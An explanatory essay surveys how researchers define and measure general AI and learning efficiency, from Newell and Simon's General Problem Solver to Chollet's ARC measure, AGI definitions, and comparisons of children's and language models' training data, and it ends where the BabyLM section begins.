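# Can general problem-solving AI learn as efficiently and adapt as readily as people, and what would show it?

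## What the question asks

Research on general problem-solving AI aims at a machine that can learn to solve unfamiliar problems of any kind from about as little experience as a person needs. Many researchers and companies call such a machine artificial general intelligence (AGI), though they disagree over what the term covers. Breadth and speed of learning need not go together. A machine might master many tasks but need far more practice at each than a person does, or it might learn quickly but only within one narrow field. Programmers have pursued both breadth and speed since the late 1950s, and a difficulty they met in their first serious attempt still shapes the debate.

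### The General Problem Solver

In August 1956 a program called the Logic Theorist, by Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, produced the first mechanical proof of a theorem. *In Pursuit of Mind* (Laird and Rosenbloom, 1992) recounts that all its methods and knowledge were specific to propositional logic, so it could do nothing else, and that its makers wanted to know whether a few general methods could work for many different tasks. In 1957 they began work on the General Problem Solver, or GPS, which *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (Newell and Simon, 1958) describes. Its central method came from Newell and Simon's studies of people thinking aloud as they worked on logic problems and puzzles. They found that people kept choosing moves by how much closer each would bring them to the goal.

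GPS uses means-ends analysis. It compares the present state with the goal and selects the operator (a permitted action) that best reduces the most important difference. If that operator cannot apply yet, GPS makes the missing condition a new goal and repeats the procedure. In Laird and Rosenbloom's example, a person at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh wants to reach an office in Menlo Park, California. The difference is more than 2,000 miles, and the best operator for that distance is a commercial flight. But the traveler is not at an airport and has no ticket. Getting to the airport therefore becomes a subproblem with a shorter distance and its own operator, perhaps a cab. The process continues until it reaches an action the traveler can perform at once, such as walking to the door.

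Nothing in this procedure is about travel. The same loop could work on logic or on the old puzzle of ferrying missionaries and cannibals across a river, and in that sense GPS was general. What it needed before it could start is another matter. Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, listed five things:

1. a description of the solution, or a test for recognizing it;
2. a set of terms for describing the states along the way;
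3. the operators, with the conditions under which each applies;
4. the differences that matter, with tests for detecting them;
5. a table connecting each difference to the operators that might reduce it.

A programmer supplied all five, and in doing so did much of the thinking. In the travel example, somebody had to decide that locations and tickets matter and that the color of the traveler's coat does not, and had to enter the fact that airplanes are good for long distances.

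A puzzle that Newell and Simon gave their subjects shows how much the description of a problem matters. In DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, each letter stands for a different digit and D is 5. A solver who thinks only of assigning digits to letters faces a long search. One who also tracks carries, and whether numbers are odd or even, can see that 5 + 5 puts a 0 under T and carries a 1. R is then the last digit of twice L plus one, so it must be odd, which rules out half the candidates. The second solver has a better description of the same puzzle, and GPS had no way to find that description for itself.

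Simon granted that much of the effort in problem solving goes into giving problems a structure, but he did not accept that the "real" work is over by the time the program starts. Newell and Simon had argued that if it were, a person facing a series of similar tasks would find only the first one a problem, because the structure would already be in place for the rest. This is a fair defense of GPS, since the tenth puzzle of a kind can still be hard. But they also conceded that the first task of a new kind has to be structured, which is what matters for a learner of unfamiliar tasks. Simon saw no reason to think that ill-structured problems required methods unknown at the time. Researchers who expect larger versions of today's systems to be enough hold a similar view about today's methods.

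### Skill, experience and range

Skill is how well a system performs a task now. Sample efficiency is how little experience it needed to reach that skill, counted in examples, words or moves. Range is the variety of tasks it can learn, including tasks its developers never prepared it for. A pocket calculator is very good at arithmetic but has almost no range. GPS had a wider range than the Logic Theorist, but people widened it by hand, one task at a time. Two students may earn the same grade in Portuguese, one after six months and the other after six years. The grade accurately measures their Portuguese, but it is a poor guide to which of them would learn Finnish faster.

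*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) argues that most AI tests mainly measure what psychologists call crystallized intelligence, the use of stored knowledge and practiced skills on familiar problems, and neglect fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems with little to go on. The ARC Prize foundation, which builds tests out of unfamiliar puzzles, argues in its *ARC-AGI Series* that developers with unlimited training data or built-in knowledge can "buy" as much skill as they like, so a high score may reflect their spending and cleverness without showing how well the system itself generalizes. The foundation follows the AI researcher François Chollet, who in 2019 defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, or how well a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks.

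The argument is sound within its limits, but skill gained through extensive training is still useful. A patient with a rare disease benefits from a correct diagnosis however many case files the system needed to learn from. A harder problem is deciding how much experience to count. A person who solves a new puzzle after three examples also has a childhood and an evolutionary history behind them. A machine's experience could be counted from the first example of the puzzle or from the first page of its training text. Depending on the choice, the same machine can look quicker to learn than a person or thousands of times slower.

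### How developers make and run a present-day model

It is hard to say where a modern language model's experience begins, because experience enters it at several points. The model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, the first stage, software feeds the network text from an enormous collection. At each point the network assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word, and the software then adjusts the weights slightly so that the actual next piece would have had a higher probability. Pretraining aims to minimize the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the actual next piece. The value of −log *p* is almost 0 when *p* is close to 1, 0.69 when *p* is one half, and 4.6 when *p* is one hundredth. Grammar, facts and habits of argument all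 help with prediction, and over trillions of repetitions the weights come to encode a good deal of each. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), enlarging this stage was the dominant approach to AGI from 2019 to 2024.

Reinforcement learning usually comes afterwards. Developers give the model problems, the model produces many attempts, and a grader scores each one, for example by checking whether a program passes its tests or a sum is right. Training then adjusts the weights to make the steps in high-scoring attempts more likely. The method works best where answers can be checked exactly, which is one reason models have improved so fast at mathematics and programming. Otherwise, developers can use human ratings or a second model's judgments, but bad answers can more easily get high scores that way.

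A model's weights normally stay fixed after training, but the model can still learn within a conversation, which is called in-context learning. Suppose a user writes that the plural of "blick" is "blickan" and the plural of "dorp" is "dorpan", and then asks for the plural of "tem". A capable model will answer "teman", although the rule exists only in that conversation. In-context learning can take very few examples, but by itself it doesn't carry the rule over to a new conversation.

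Models can also work on a problem before they answer it. In 2022 researchers found that prompting a language model to write out intermediate steps improved its reasoning. Developers later trained models to do this by default, and OpenAI's o1 and o3 were early examples. Each written step becomes part of the text from which the model generates the next, so it can try an approach, find a contradiction and start again. This uses more computation on each problem but doesn't change the model's weights.

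Finally, the harness is the software around the model. A model turns an input into an output. The harness assembles that input, runs any program the model writes, returns the result, and may save notes for later. Two teams can get very different scores by putting the same model in different harnesses, so a score reflects both the model and the harness. The harness can also bring back the old problem of GPS. If engineers write into it the goal, the features that matter and the actions worth trying, they have done part of what Simon's programmer did. *ARC-AGI-3*, a set of small interactive games, deliberately prevents part of this by giving players a few possible actions without stating the goal, which was the first item on Simon's list.

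### What would count as AGI

The rival definitions of AGI differ mainly in which of these things they measure. The ARC Prize Foundation, in *ARC-AGI-3*, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill that a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Testing for this would mean giving a person and a machine the same unfamiliar task and comparing what each needs to learn it. Existing expertise is only weak evidence of this ability. The foundation's own tests, which use grid puzzles and simple games, cover only a small part of "any skill". A machine that fails them doesn't meet the definition, but passing them isn't enough to show that it does.

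OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". By this definition, the evidence comes from workplaces, and how the system learned is irrelevant. A machine that needed a million practice runs to master bookkeeping counts as much as one that needed an afternoon. ARC Prize calls this a useful goal but the wrong measure of intelligence. Doing jobs well and adapting readily may be more closely related than that criticism suggests, since jobs keep producing new situations, and a system that could not adapt would probably do worse than people at many jobs. OpenAI has meanwhile become less strict about the term. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes new company principles that shift the focus from a future AGI to present concerns. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president,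 Greg Brockman, called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" and closed the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took these remarks as a sign that AGI had become a marketing term.

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, says AGI must have the full range of human cognitive abilities, including those the most gifted people have shown, such as inventing new scientific theories. A system with even one lasting gap would not qualify. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, sets a lower standard with "Minimal AGI", which he defines as an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive things that people can typically do. A machine could meet Legg's standard with ordinary competence in all of these, without ever having an original idea in physics.

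In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to turn a standard of this kind into a number. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and they assess it with the kinds of tests psychologists give people. They derived ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which is based on a century of statistical work on such tests. These include general knowledge, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, and the storage of new long-term memories. Each ability is worth 10%, and 100% means AGI. They leave out physical skills and don't measure economic value. Equal weighting makes the total easy to read but can also make it misleading. A system with full marks on nine abilities and none for memory storage would score 90%, which sounds close to success, even though it couldn't retain anything from last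 week.

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, counts as AGI under some definitions and falls well short under others. Hendrycks and colleagues gave it 57%, up from 27% for GPT-4, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, and zero for memory storage. That left it well short of AGI by their definition. But it comfortably meets a definition that requires only outperforming a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) tested this looser claim about the models of the time against several families of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim held only under the family that measures task performance. It did not hold under the psychometric and skill-acquisition families, and it could not be settled under the economic one without evidence that machines were replacing labor. Aguilera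 Briones did all the scoring alone, so the individual ratings deserve some caution. The two definitions conflict regardless of those ratings, because outperforming a well-educated adult on many tasks is much easier than matching that adult's whole range.

Definitions of AGI still conflict in December 2026, although the systems they are applied to are much stronger. The best scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from below 1% in March to 99.9% in September under one test setup. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, credited GPT-6 Astra with rapid learning but found no proof that it outperformed people at most economically valuable work. By that reading, OpenAI's president had welcomed the AGI era before there was proof that the system met the definition in OpenAI's own charter.

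## Measuring intelligence as efficiency of learning

The ARC Prize Foundation defines AGI as a machine that can acquire skills as efficiently as a human. Efficiency is a ratio, so measuring it requires choosing a numerator, a denominator, and their units. Chollet (2019) made these choices in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, which also introduced the first ARC puzzles, where a solver works out a rule from a few pairs of colored grids.

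### Why skill alone proves little

For decades, AI researchers built machines to do tasks that seem to require intelligence when people do them, above all chess. We can fairly safely infer that a person who plays chess well is intelligent. Nobody is born knowing how to play, so a strong player must have learned, and the ability to learn chess is probably useful for other things too. We can't infer the same about a chess machine, because its developers can produce the skill by building in knowledge or supplying data. With unlimited data, even a program that looked up the nearest stored position would play well.

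Legg and Hutter (2007) argue in *Universal Intelligence* that if the rules of chess were changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat him in 1997, would be useless until people reprogrammed it.

Kasparov's advantage here is generalization, the ability to handle situations unlike those already met. Chollet ranks systems by how broadly they generalize. A tic-tac-toe program that works through every possible game doesn't generalize at all, because no game is new to it. Local generalization covers new cases of a familiar kind. For example, a classifier trained on many labeled photographs of cats and dogs can sort new ones. Broad generalization covers a whole category of activity, including situations nobody foresaw. A household robot that could make a cup of coffee in a stranger's kitchen would have it. Extreme generalization covers entirely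 new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. In 2019, the only examples Chollet could give were living things.

This ranking has a loophole because a situation can be new to the machine but familiar to the people who built it. Most positions a chess program faces are new to it, but its programmers have studied thousands like them and written what they learned into its rules. Chollet therefore asks for developer-aware generalization, the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developers have encountered. By this standard, a test of GPS also tests the programmer who gave it its table of differences and operators.

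### The formula

Chollet measures skill-acquisition efficiency over a stated scope of tasks using three quantities: priors, experience and generalization difficulty. To quantify these, he uses algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in something by the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces it. In an example from Legg and Hutter, a string of a trillion zeros contains little information because a tiny program can print 0 in a loop. For a trillion coin tosses, there is almost certainly no program much shorter than the full list of results. H(x) is the length of the shortest program that produces x, and H(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that produces x when given y as input. If y is a nearly finished version of x, then H(x | y) is small.

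The system first trains on a task through a sequence of situations and feedback, which Chollet calls a curriculum. It then produces a program for doing the task, and the examiner scores that program on new situations. Let S be the shortest program that reaches the required skill in the evaluation, and R the shortest program that does as well as possible in training.

Generalization difficulty is the share of S still missing when R and the untrained system are both available:

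GD = H(S | R, untrained system) / H(S)

Suppose a delivery robot trains only on days when every bridge is open, and the evaluation includes days when some are closed. The rule "take the shortest road" works perfectly in training but is inadequate in the evaluation, so generalization difficulty (GD) is high. GD would be zero if the evaluation also had only open bridges. It would also be zero if engineers had built the rules for closures into the robot beforehand, which is how the mathematics accounts for developer-aware generalization. Chollet's prose describes GD as the share of the solution that training explains, but his formula gives the share that training leaves unexplained. The final score makes sense only with the formula's definition.

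Priors are the share of S that the system contains before training:

P = [H(S) − H(S | untrained system)] / H(S)

Only relevant knowledge counts. A delivery robot that also knows the kings of France loses nothing by it.

At each step, experience, or E, increases by the amount of information about S that is in the new data and not yet in the system, again as a share of H(S). A lesson the system has already absorbed therefore adds nothing to E. But useful information in the data counts whether or not the system takes it in, so a lesson that the system ignores or forgets adds to E again when it comes back.

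The full measure combines these:

I = average over tasks of [ ω · θ · Σ p(C) · GD / (P + E) ]

Here θ is the level of skill the system has to reach, and ω is a weight that reflects how much that skill matters and makes tasks scored on different scales comparable. The sum includes only the curricula C that bring the system up to θ, with each curriculum's term multiplied by its probability p(C).

A toy example with invented numbers may help. The shortest solution to some task is 1,000 bits long. Two systems begin with 200 bits of relevant knowledge each, and both always reach the required skill. The first needs 300 bits' worth of experience to get there and the second needs 800. Let ω and θ be 1, and let GD be 0.8 for both. (That is an assumption, since GD can vary with the learner and the curriculum.)

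| | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Priors (P) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Experience (E) | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| P + E | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Score, 0.8 / (P + E) | 1.6 | 0.8 |

The two systems would look equal on an exam at the end of training. The first can succeed with half the information in S because it can use any program that reaches the threshold, not just the shortest. If it reached the threshold with only half of a set of equally likely curricula, its score would fall to 0.8, the same as that of the slower but more reliable second system.

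### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

Twelve years earlier, Legg and Hutter had proposed a measure based on performance. They took intelligence to be an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and made the range as wide as they could. In their framework an agent, π, sends actions to an environment, μ, which sends back an observation and a number called the reward. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect there, with a ceiling of 1. Universal intelligence is

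Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where the sum covers every computable environment that respects the ceiling, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight. One that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about a thousandth, and one that takes 20 bits about a millionth.

Infinitely many environments cannot all count equally, and Legg and Hutter justify this particular weighting by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 to follow. A fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next, but few people would expect that. The weighting rewards agents that, on average, act on the simplest hypothesis that fits their observations.

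Deep Blue scores very low on this measure because it does well in just one rather complex environment. A crude learner that records which actions brought reward after each observation, and usually repeats the best one, scores higher because it can exploit simple regularities almost anywhere. Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI, which no computer can run, has the maximum score. It considers every computable explanation of its history and chooses the action with the highest expected reward.

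Chollet's measure, like Legg and Hutter's Υ, penalizes narrowness, but the two treat built-in knowledge very differently. Υ depends only on reward, so an agent could score well because its designers had loaded it with answers for a huge range of environments. Legg and Hutter accept this even for an "unfeasibly gigantic look-up table of precomputed answers". In Chollet's formula, the same table would score zero on any task it covered, because it would have nothing left to generalize to. Speed of learning affects Υ, since an agent loses reward while it is still learning, but a fast learner and an agent that knew the answers from the start can get the same score. That difference is unimportant for describing powerful, flexible machines, which was Legg and Hutter's aim, but it is essential to any comparison of how machines and people learn.

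### Core knowledge and matched priors

People have priors too. Spelke and Kinzler (2007) argue in *Core knowledge* that human thought rests partly on four systems, which represent objects, actions, number and space, and perhaps on a fifth for social partners. Their companion paper, *Core systems in human cognition* (Kinzler and Spelke, 2007), draws on studies of infants, non-human adult primates, and children and adults in diverse cultures. Schooling is unlikely to explain what all these groups share. In a typical infant experiment, researchers stage an event that should be impossible, such as an object hovering in midair or vanishing, and look for signs of surprise.

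Chollet adapted this list for testing machines. His version includes the persistence of objects, the goals of agents, small numbers with elementary arithmetic, and basic geometry. He argues that a test comparing machines with people should state the priors it assumes and assume only priors from this list. Otherwise one side may start with more of the solution, and a difference in scores will reflect that head start as well as speed of learning. ARC Prize gives the example of a test in written English, which would disadvantage an AI without extensive training on text and every human who doesn't know English.

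Psychologists have not agreed on a list of core knowledge systems. In *Precis of What Babies Know*, Spelke now counts at least six, listing places and geometry separately and including social beings as a full system. *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain*, a 2024 brain-imaging study, presents core knowledge as the strongest version of one hypothesis about why certain events surprise infants. Chollet acknowledged in 2019 that science might not understand these priors well and that his puzzles might not capture them fully.

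If a test of adults measures learning only from when the test begins, its designer doesn't need to know whether evolution or early childhood taught people that objects persist. Either way, that knowledge is part of a person's priors, just as what a language model learned in pretraining is part of the model's. It is harder to match the model's priors to the person's. A designer can write puzzles that require only core knowledge, but cannot remove anything else a model has learned. The designer can at most make that other knowledge useless, and this fails if the model has already learned from many similar puzzles.

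### Objections to the definition

Some doubt that efficiency of learning is what people mean by intelligence. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, one speaker likes Chollet's definition but had always thought of intelligence as a capacity. The other grants that efficiency in acquiring skills is one manifestation of intelligence, but doubts that the broad everyday notion reduces to it. The second speaker seems right, since an elderly judge may be slow to learn a new card game and still have excellent judgment. Chollet's measure suits a question about learning, but it is a poor guide to how much a system already knows or can do.

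A more technical difficulty is that nobody can compute the quantities. Compressing a string gives an upper limit on the length of its shortest description, but no general method can prove that there is no shorter one. The problem is milder for Legg and Hutter's measure, because environments with short programs dominate the sum. A tester can approximate the measure by generating programs at random, running the agent in the environments they describe, and weighting the results by program length. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, developed a prototype and used it to evaluate several artificial agents. Chollet's terms are harder to approximate because they depend on differences and ratios between shortest lengths, and overestimates of those lengths may not cancel out. By his own account, the first ARC puzzles came with no measurement of their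 generalization difficulty.

Legg and Hutter defend their own measure by distinguishing a definition from a test, and they compare intelligence to randomness. If mathematicians defined a random sequence as one that passes a particular set of statistical tests, somebody could construct a patterned sequence that passed them. Legg and Hutter think it is better to keep the strict definition and accept that every test of it will be imperfect. The same defense works for Chollet's formula, but it limits what a benchmark can show. The formula can guide the design of a test, but a benchmark score is not a value of I, or even an estimate with known error.

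The choice and weighting of tasks can also decide which system scores higher. If one system scores 1.6 on puzzles and 0.4 on reading, and another scores 0.8 and 1.0, the first leads by 1.0 to 0.9 with equal weights. Doubling the weight on reading puts the second ahead by 1.4 to 1.2. Chollet accepts that intelligence is always relative to a scope of tasks, including human intelligence. People are good at finding a short route through a set of points, but they do worse than a very simple rule of thumb on the closely related problem of finding the longest route. In his view, human intelligence is broad but specialized for the kinds of problems humans face, so anyone comparing a system with people should use tasks within that range and say so.

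A measure that includes every computable environment still requires a choice about how much weight each one gets. Legg and Hutter use Occam's razor to give more weight to environments with shorter programs, but a program's length depends on the language it is written in. They concede that changing the reference machine, which fixes this language, can change the ranking of agents. They expect the effect to be minor for highly capable agents and simple reference machines, but had no elegant solution. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as grounds for the weighting. Since somebody has to choose, explicitly limiting the measure to a human scope at least lets others inspect the choice.

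Chollet's formula does not account for computation. Two systems that learn equally well from the same three examples get the same score, even if one takes a second on a laptop and the other occupies a data center for a week. Chollet deliberately left out computation, along with time, energy and risk, but noted that these kinds of efficiency could be added. Legg and Hutter go further and argue that the definition of intelligence should not include resources. They point out that nobody would consider a rat with human learning abilities more intelligent than a human merely because its brain is smaller. In its later practice, according to Vahdati and colleagues, the ARC benchmark treats computing cost as part of measuring capability, so success through massive expense doesn't count as human-like.

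Computing cost and experience are hard to separate, because computation can partly replace data. A system that invents its own practice problems gets no new information from outside, so by Chollet's accounting the practice may count as almost no experience, however much electricity it uses. If developers generate the problems and train the system on them before the test, the relevant information counts as priors. An examiner who sees only the final answers cannot tell which happened. It therefore makes sense to report computing cost beside the score, not in the ratio, so that readers can see which kind of efficiency a system has.

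Any test samples only a few kinds of task, and a family of grid puzzles may poorly represent all the things people can learn. Once developers know the family, they can have a model write and solve similar puzzles, check the answers, and train on the successful reasoning, possibly millions of times. A test that seemed to require broad generalization then requires only local generalization. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation says it believes this happened with its first two puzzle sets, whether or not anyone intended it. When Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think was given grids of plain integers, it called 3 green and 6 magenta. ARC uses those colors for those numbers, but the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor any color code.

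New puzzles can fix that problem for a while, but they don't show that skill at puzzles goes with quick learning elsewhere. Psychologists trust IQ tests largely because the scores predict other things, especially academic performance. A machine test would need similar support, such as evidence that high-scoring systems also need less training for an unfamiliar job. In 2019, Chollet listed the lack of established validity among ARC's weaknesses, along with the limited size and diversity of the puzzle set.

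Finally, the formula assumes that the task comes with a scoring rule, so it covers learning to reach a goal but not deciding which goals are worth having. A scientist makes that kind of decision when dropping one research question for a more promising one. Universal intelligence has the same gap, because the environment issues the rewards. *ARC-AGI-3* fills part of the gap by hiding the objective, so the player must infer what counts as winning, but a designer still chose that objective in advance.

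### What a practical test has to control

For Chollet, a fair comparison is between two systems with similar priors and similar amounts of experience on the same range of tasks, which neither knows in advance. The system that ends up with more skill is the more intelligent. A tester can also fix the level of skill and count the experience needed to reach it, as ARC-AGI-3 does when it compares a machine's moves with a human baseline. Either way, the tester has to give the machine and the person the same tasks and standard of success, and count their experience in the same unit. Any unit will leave something out. The number of moves in a game reflects how much a player had to try, but it doesn't include the reasoning steps between moves, so the ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard shows the cost of each run separately.

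Keeping the test tasks secret is necessary but insufficient, because secret tasks may closely resemble public ones. *ARC-AGI-3* published 25 games as a demonstration and held back 110, which were deliberately made harder and different in kind. The games also had to differ from one another, so that learning one would not reveal how to play the next. The designers checked this by comparing program lengths. If a single program can solve two games and is at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions joined together, the games probably have too much in common. The true shortest programs still cannot be found, but programs that people can write are enough to catch an obvious duplicate.

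Testers can control the tasks more easily than they can control how developers prepare for them. The foundation's official results exclude systems specially prepared for the games, whether by training on imitations of them or by writing strategies into the harness, and every model gets the same short prompt. A handcrafted harness is easy to exclude, but special training is harder to rule out because outside testers usually cannot inspect what a commercial model was trained on, and even the developer may not know everything in an enormous collection of text.

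Even when a test is original and perfectly secret, people and AI systems come to it with unequal prior experience. A tester who wants to count that experience has to estimate how much of it a childhood or a pretraining run contains.

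## How much data people and language models learn from

By adolescence, a person has heard or read between 10 million and 100 million words. The largest language models train on the equivalent of many trillions of words. Writers on AI often cite this gap as proof that machines learn inefficiently, but seldom explain where the figures come from or whether they measure the same thing.

### Counting the words

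People encounter 10 million to 100 million words by adolescence, according to Saldaña Ulloa (2026) in *Reading Without a Reader*, and *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) puts the total at about 100 million by age 13. Estimates for small children differ widely. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, cite roughly 50 million words by age five, or more than 27,000 a day. But Popescu-Belis (2026), in *Conversational Agents and the Understanding of Human Language*, says children in their first years hear at most a few thousand a day, and even 5,000 a day would total only about 9 million by age five. The difference probably depends largely on whether researchers count only speech addressed to the child or everything within earshot, including television.

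Developers measure training data in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads and predicts. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, and Alibaba reported 36 trillion for Qwen3 in 2025. *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* (Korchinski, Favero and Wyart, 2026) gives a range of 10 trillion to 100 trillion for frontier models. Even research models are now trained on trillions of tokens. *Grouped Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) compares two designs, one with 69 billion weights, after training each on 5 trillion tokens.

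Dividing 10^13 tokens by 10^8 words gives 100,000. An English token is about three quarters of a word, so the ratio in words is about 75,000. A person reading 250 words a minute without sleeping would need about 57,000 years to read 10^13 tokens. Published versions of the ratio aren't always reliable. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* describes the gap as three to four orders of magnitude, but its figures for Llama 3 and a 13-year-old differ by a factor of 150,000, which is more than five orders of magnitude.

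The ratio is a poor measure of sample efficiency because the two learners end up with different skills. Developers chose to use ten trillion tokens to train a system that writes software, drafts contracts and answers questions in dozens of languages, and no 13-year-old can do all that. A better measure would be the number of tokens a model needs to match a 13-year-old at something both can do, which would vary by skill. Saldaña Ulloa treats all such comparisons as accurate only to an order of magnitude, because web text differs from speech addressed to children, and children also see, touch and get replies while they learn.

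### What the eyes add

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks for vision, argued in 2024 that counting words leaves out most of what a child learns from. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds. About two million nerve fibers run from the eyes to the brain, and LeCun first estimated that each carries 10 bytes a second, for a total of about 10^15 bytes. That is about 50 times as much as a language model's training text of 10^13 tokens, which at two bytes each comes to 2 × 10^13 bytes. In later talks he lowered his estimate to one byte a second per fiber, which gives about 10^14 bytes, roughly the size of the largest text collections.

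The lower figure is easier to defend. *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain* (Koch et al., 2006) estimates from recordings of guinea pig retinas that a human eye sends about 10 million bits a second. Two eyes would then send 2.5 megabytes a second, which is close to LeCun's revised assumption. By this count, the famous ratio disappears. But a child looking around the same kitchen for an hour receives billions of bytes and learns very little from most of them, so the amount of data is a weak guide to how much the child learns.

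People blind from birth are a better guide to how much sight contributes to learning language. Campbell, Casillas and Bergelson (2024) compared the vocabularies of 40 children blind from birth with those of more than 6,500 sighted children. The blind children were about half a year behind on average, with wide variation, but they knew the same kinds of words. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) found that blind adults share much of what sighted adults know about the shape, size and texture of animals, though they agree less about color. Deaf children whose parents sign learn to sign at roughly the same ages as hearing children learn to talk. Deaf children who get no usable language until late childhood often have lasting trouble with grammar, even if they see well.

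Being unable to see delays a child's language by some months, but going without language sets it back far more. So LeCun's 10^14 bytes of visual input can't be the main reason that 10^8 words are enough for a child to learn language. These cases don't show that words alone would be enough, because blind children still handle objects, move about and get answers to what they say.

### The evolution argument

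Another reply is that evolution served as pretraining. On this view, a newborn is like a model already trained on trillions of tokens, and childhood is only a short final stage of training.

Anthony Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, accepted much of this. A foal can stand within hours of birth, which leaves little time for learning, and Zador argued that much animal behavior comes from wiring present at birth. But the genome has to encode that wiring, and he calculated how little it can hold. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, or 2 bits, so the genome holds at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. The brain has around 10^11 neurons with at least 1,000 connections each. Identifying the neuron at the far end of one connection takes about 37 bits, since 2^37 is a little more than 10^11. A full list of 10^14 connections would therefore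 need 3.7 × 10^15 bits, about 600,000 times the genome's capacity. The genome can hold rules for growing a brain but not a complete wiring diagram, a limit Zador called the genomic bottleneck.

The weights of a pretrained model are much more like the wiring diagram than like the genome. At two bytes per weight, a model with 69 billion weights takes up 138 gigabytes, more than 180 times the maximum for the genome, much of which has nothing to do with the brain.

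However, the limit is looser than it sounds. Mollica and Piantadosi (2019) estimated that an adult English speaker has stored about 1.5 megabytes of information about the language, nearly all of it about words and their meanings. The genome could hold that 500 times over. Vocabulary can't be inherited, since a baby with Korean parents who grows up in Brazil speaks Portuguese. But syntax takes up less than a kilobyte in the same estimate, so grammatical principles common to all languages would easily fit in the genome. Noam Chomsky has long argued that children must inherit such principles, because the sentences they hear are consistent with endless different grammars, and Zador's arithmetic can't settle whether he is right.

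People probably inherit both knowledge and ways of learning. The knowledge would include the core notions of objects, number and agents that psychologists study in infants. The ways of learning would include which connections change and when, what feels rewarding, and what deserves attention. Such rules can be very compact. For example, the code that defines a language model and its training procedure can fit in a few kilobytes. The best evidence that people inherit good learning rules, and not just useful facts, is how well they do at things evolution could not have prepared them for. As Saldaña Ulloa points out, writing is only about five thousand years old, too recent for natural selection to have shaped an organ for it, and children learn to read with parts of the brain that evolved for other purposes.

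Evolution also resembles AI research more than it resembles pretraining. It produced many designs, kept the ones that worked, and passed on a short recipe from which each new brain has to start again. Researchers have done much the same with network designs and training methods. A comparison that counts evolution towards a child's learning should also count the decades of discarded designs behind a language model, and the fact that people whose brains had already evolved wrote its training text. Inheritance helps to explain how a child can manage with 10^8 words, but it isn't equivalent to training on 10^13 words.

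### What ten times more data buys

Developers went on enlarging their text collections because the results were predictable. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to the results:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, the average of −log *p* that pretraining reduces. N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because the preceding text does not always determine the next word. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited data. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

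With b at 0.28, ten times as much data divides the third term by 10^0.28, or 1.9. This penalty falls from 0.34 at 100 billion tokens to 0.18 at a trillion and 0.09 at 10 trillion. The first increase adds 900 billion tokens and raises the typical probability of the correct next token by about 18%. The second adds ten times as many tokens, 9 trillion, but raises that probability by only 9%.

The formula also implies that larger models need less data to reach the same loss. A smaller size penalty leaves more room for a data penalty. For a target loss of 2.1, the fitted values give:

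| Weights | Tokens needed |
|---|---|
| 1 billion | 64 trillion |
| 10 billion | 310 billion |
| 100 billion | 106 billion |
| No limit | 52 billion |

Increasing a model's size from 1 billion to 10 billion weights cuts the data it needs by a factor of 200, but adding weights beyond that soon stops reducing it much further. The reason size helps is less certain than the effect itself. One plausible explanation is that a small network has to use its few weights for the most common patterns, while a large one has room to store patterns that appear only a few times in its training data.

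These values are now mainly of historical interest. When Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) refitted the published results, they got a data exponent of about 0.37, which would mean that extra data helps more than the original values imply. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, found 0.23 to 0.24 in smaller experiments, which would mean it helps less. Depending on the exponent, halving the data penalty takes between 7 and 19 times as much text. Removing the last part of the penalty would take a great deal of text at any exponent in this range.

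### BabyLM

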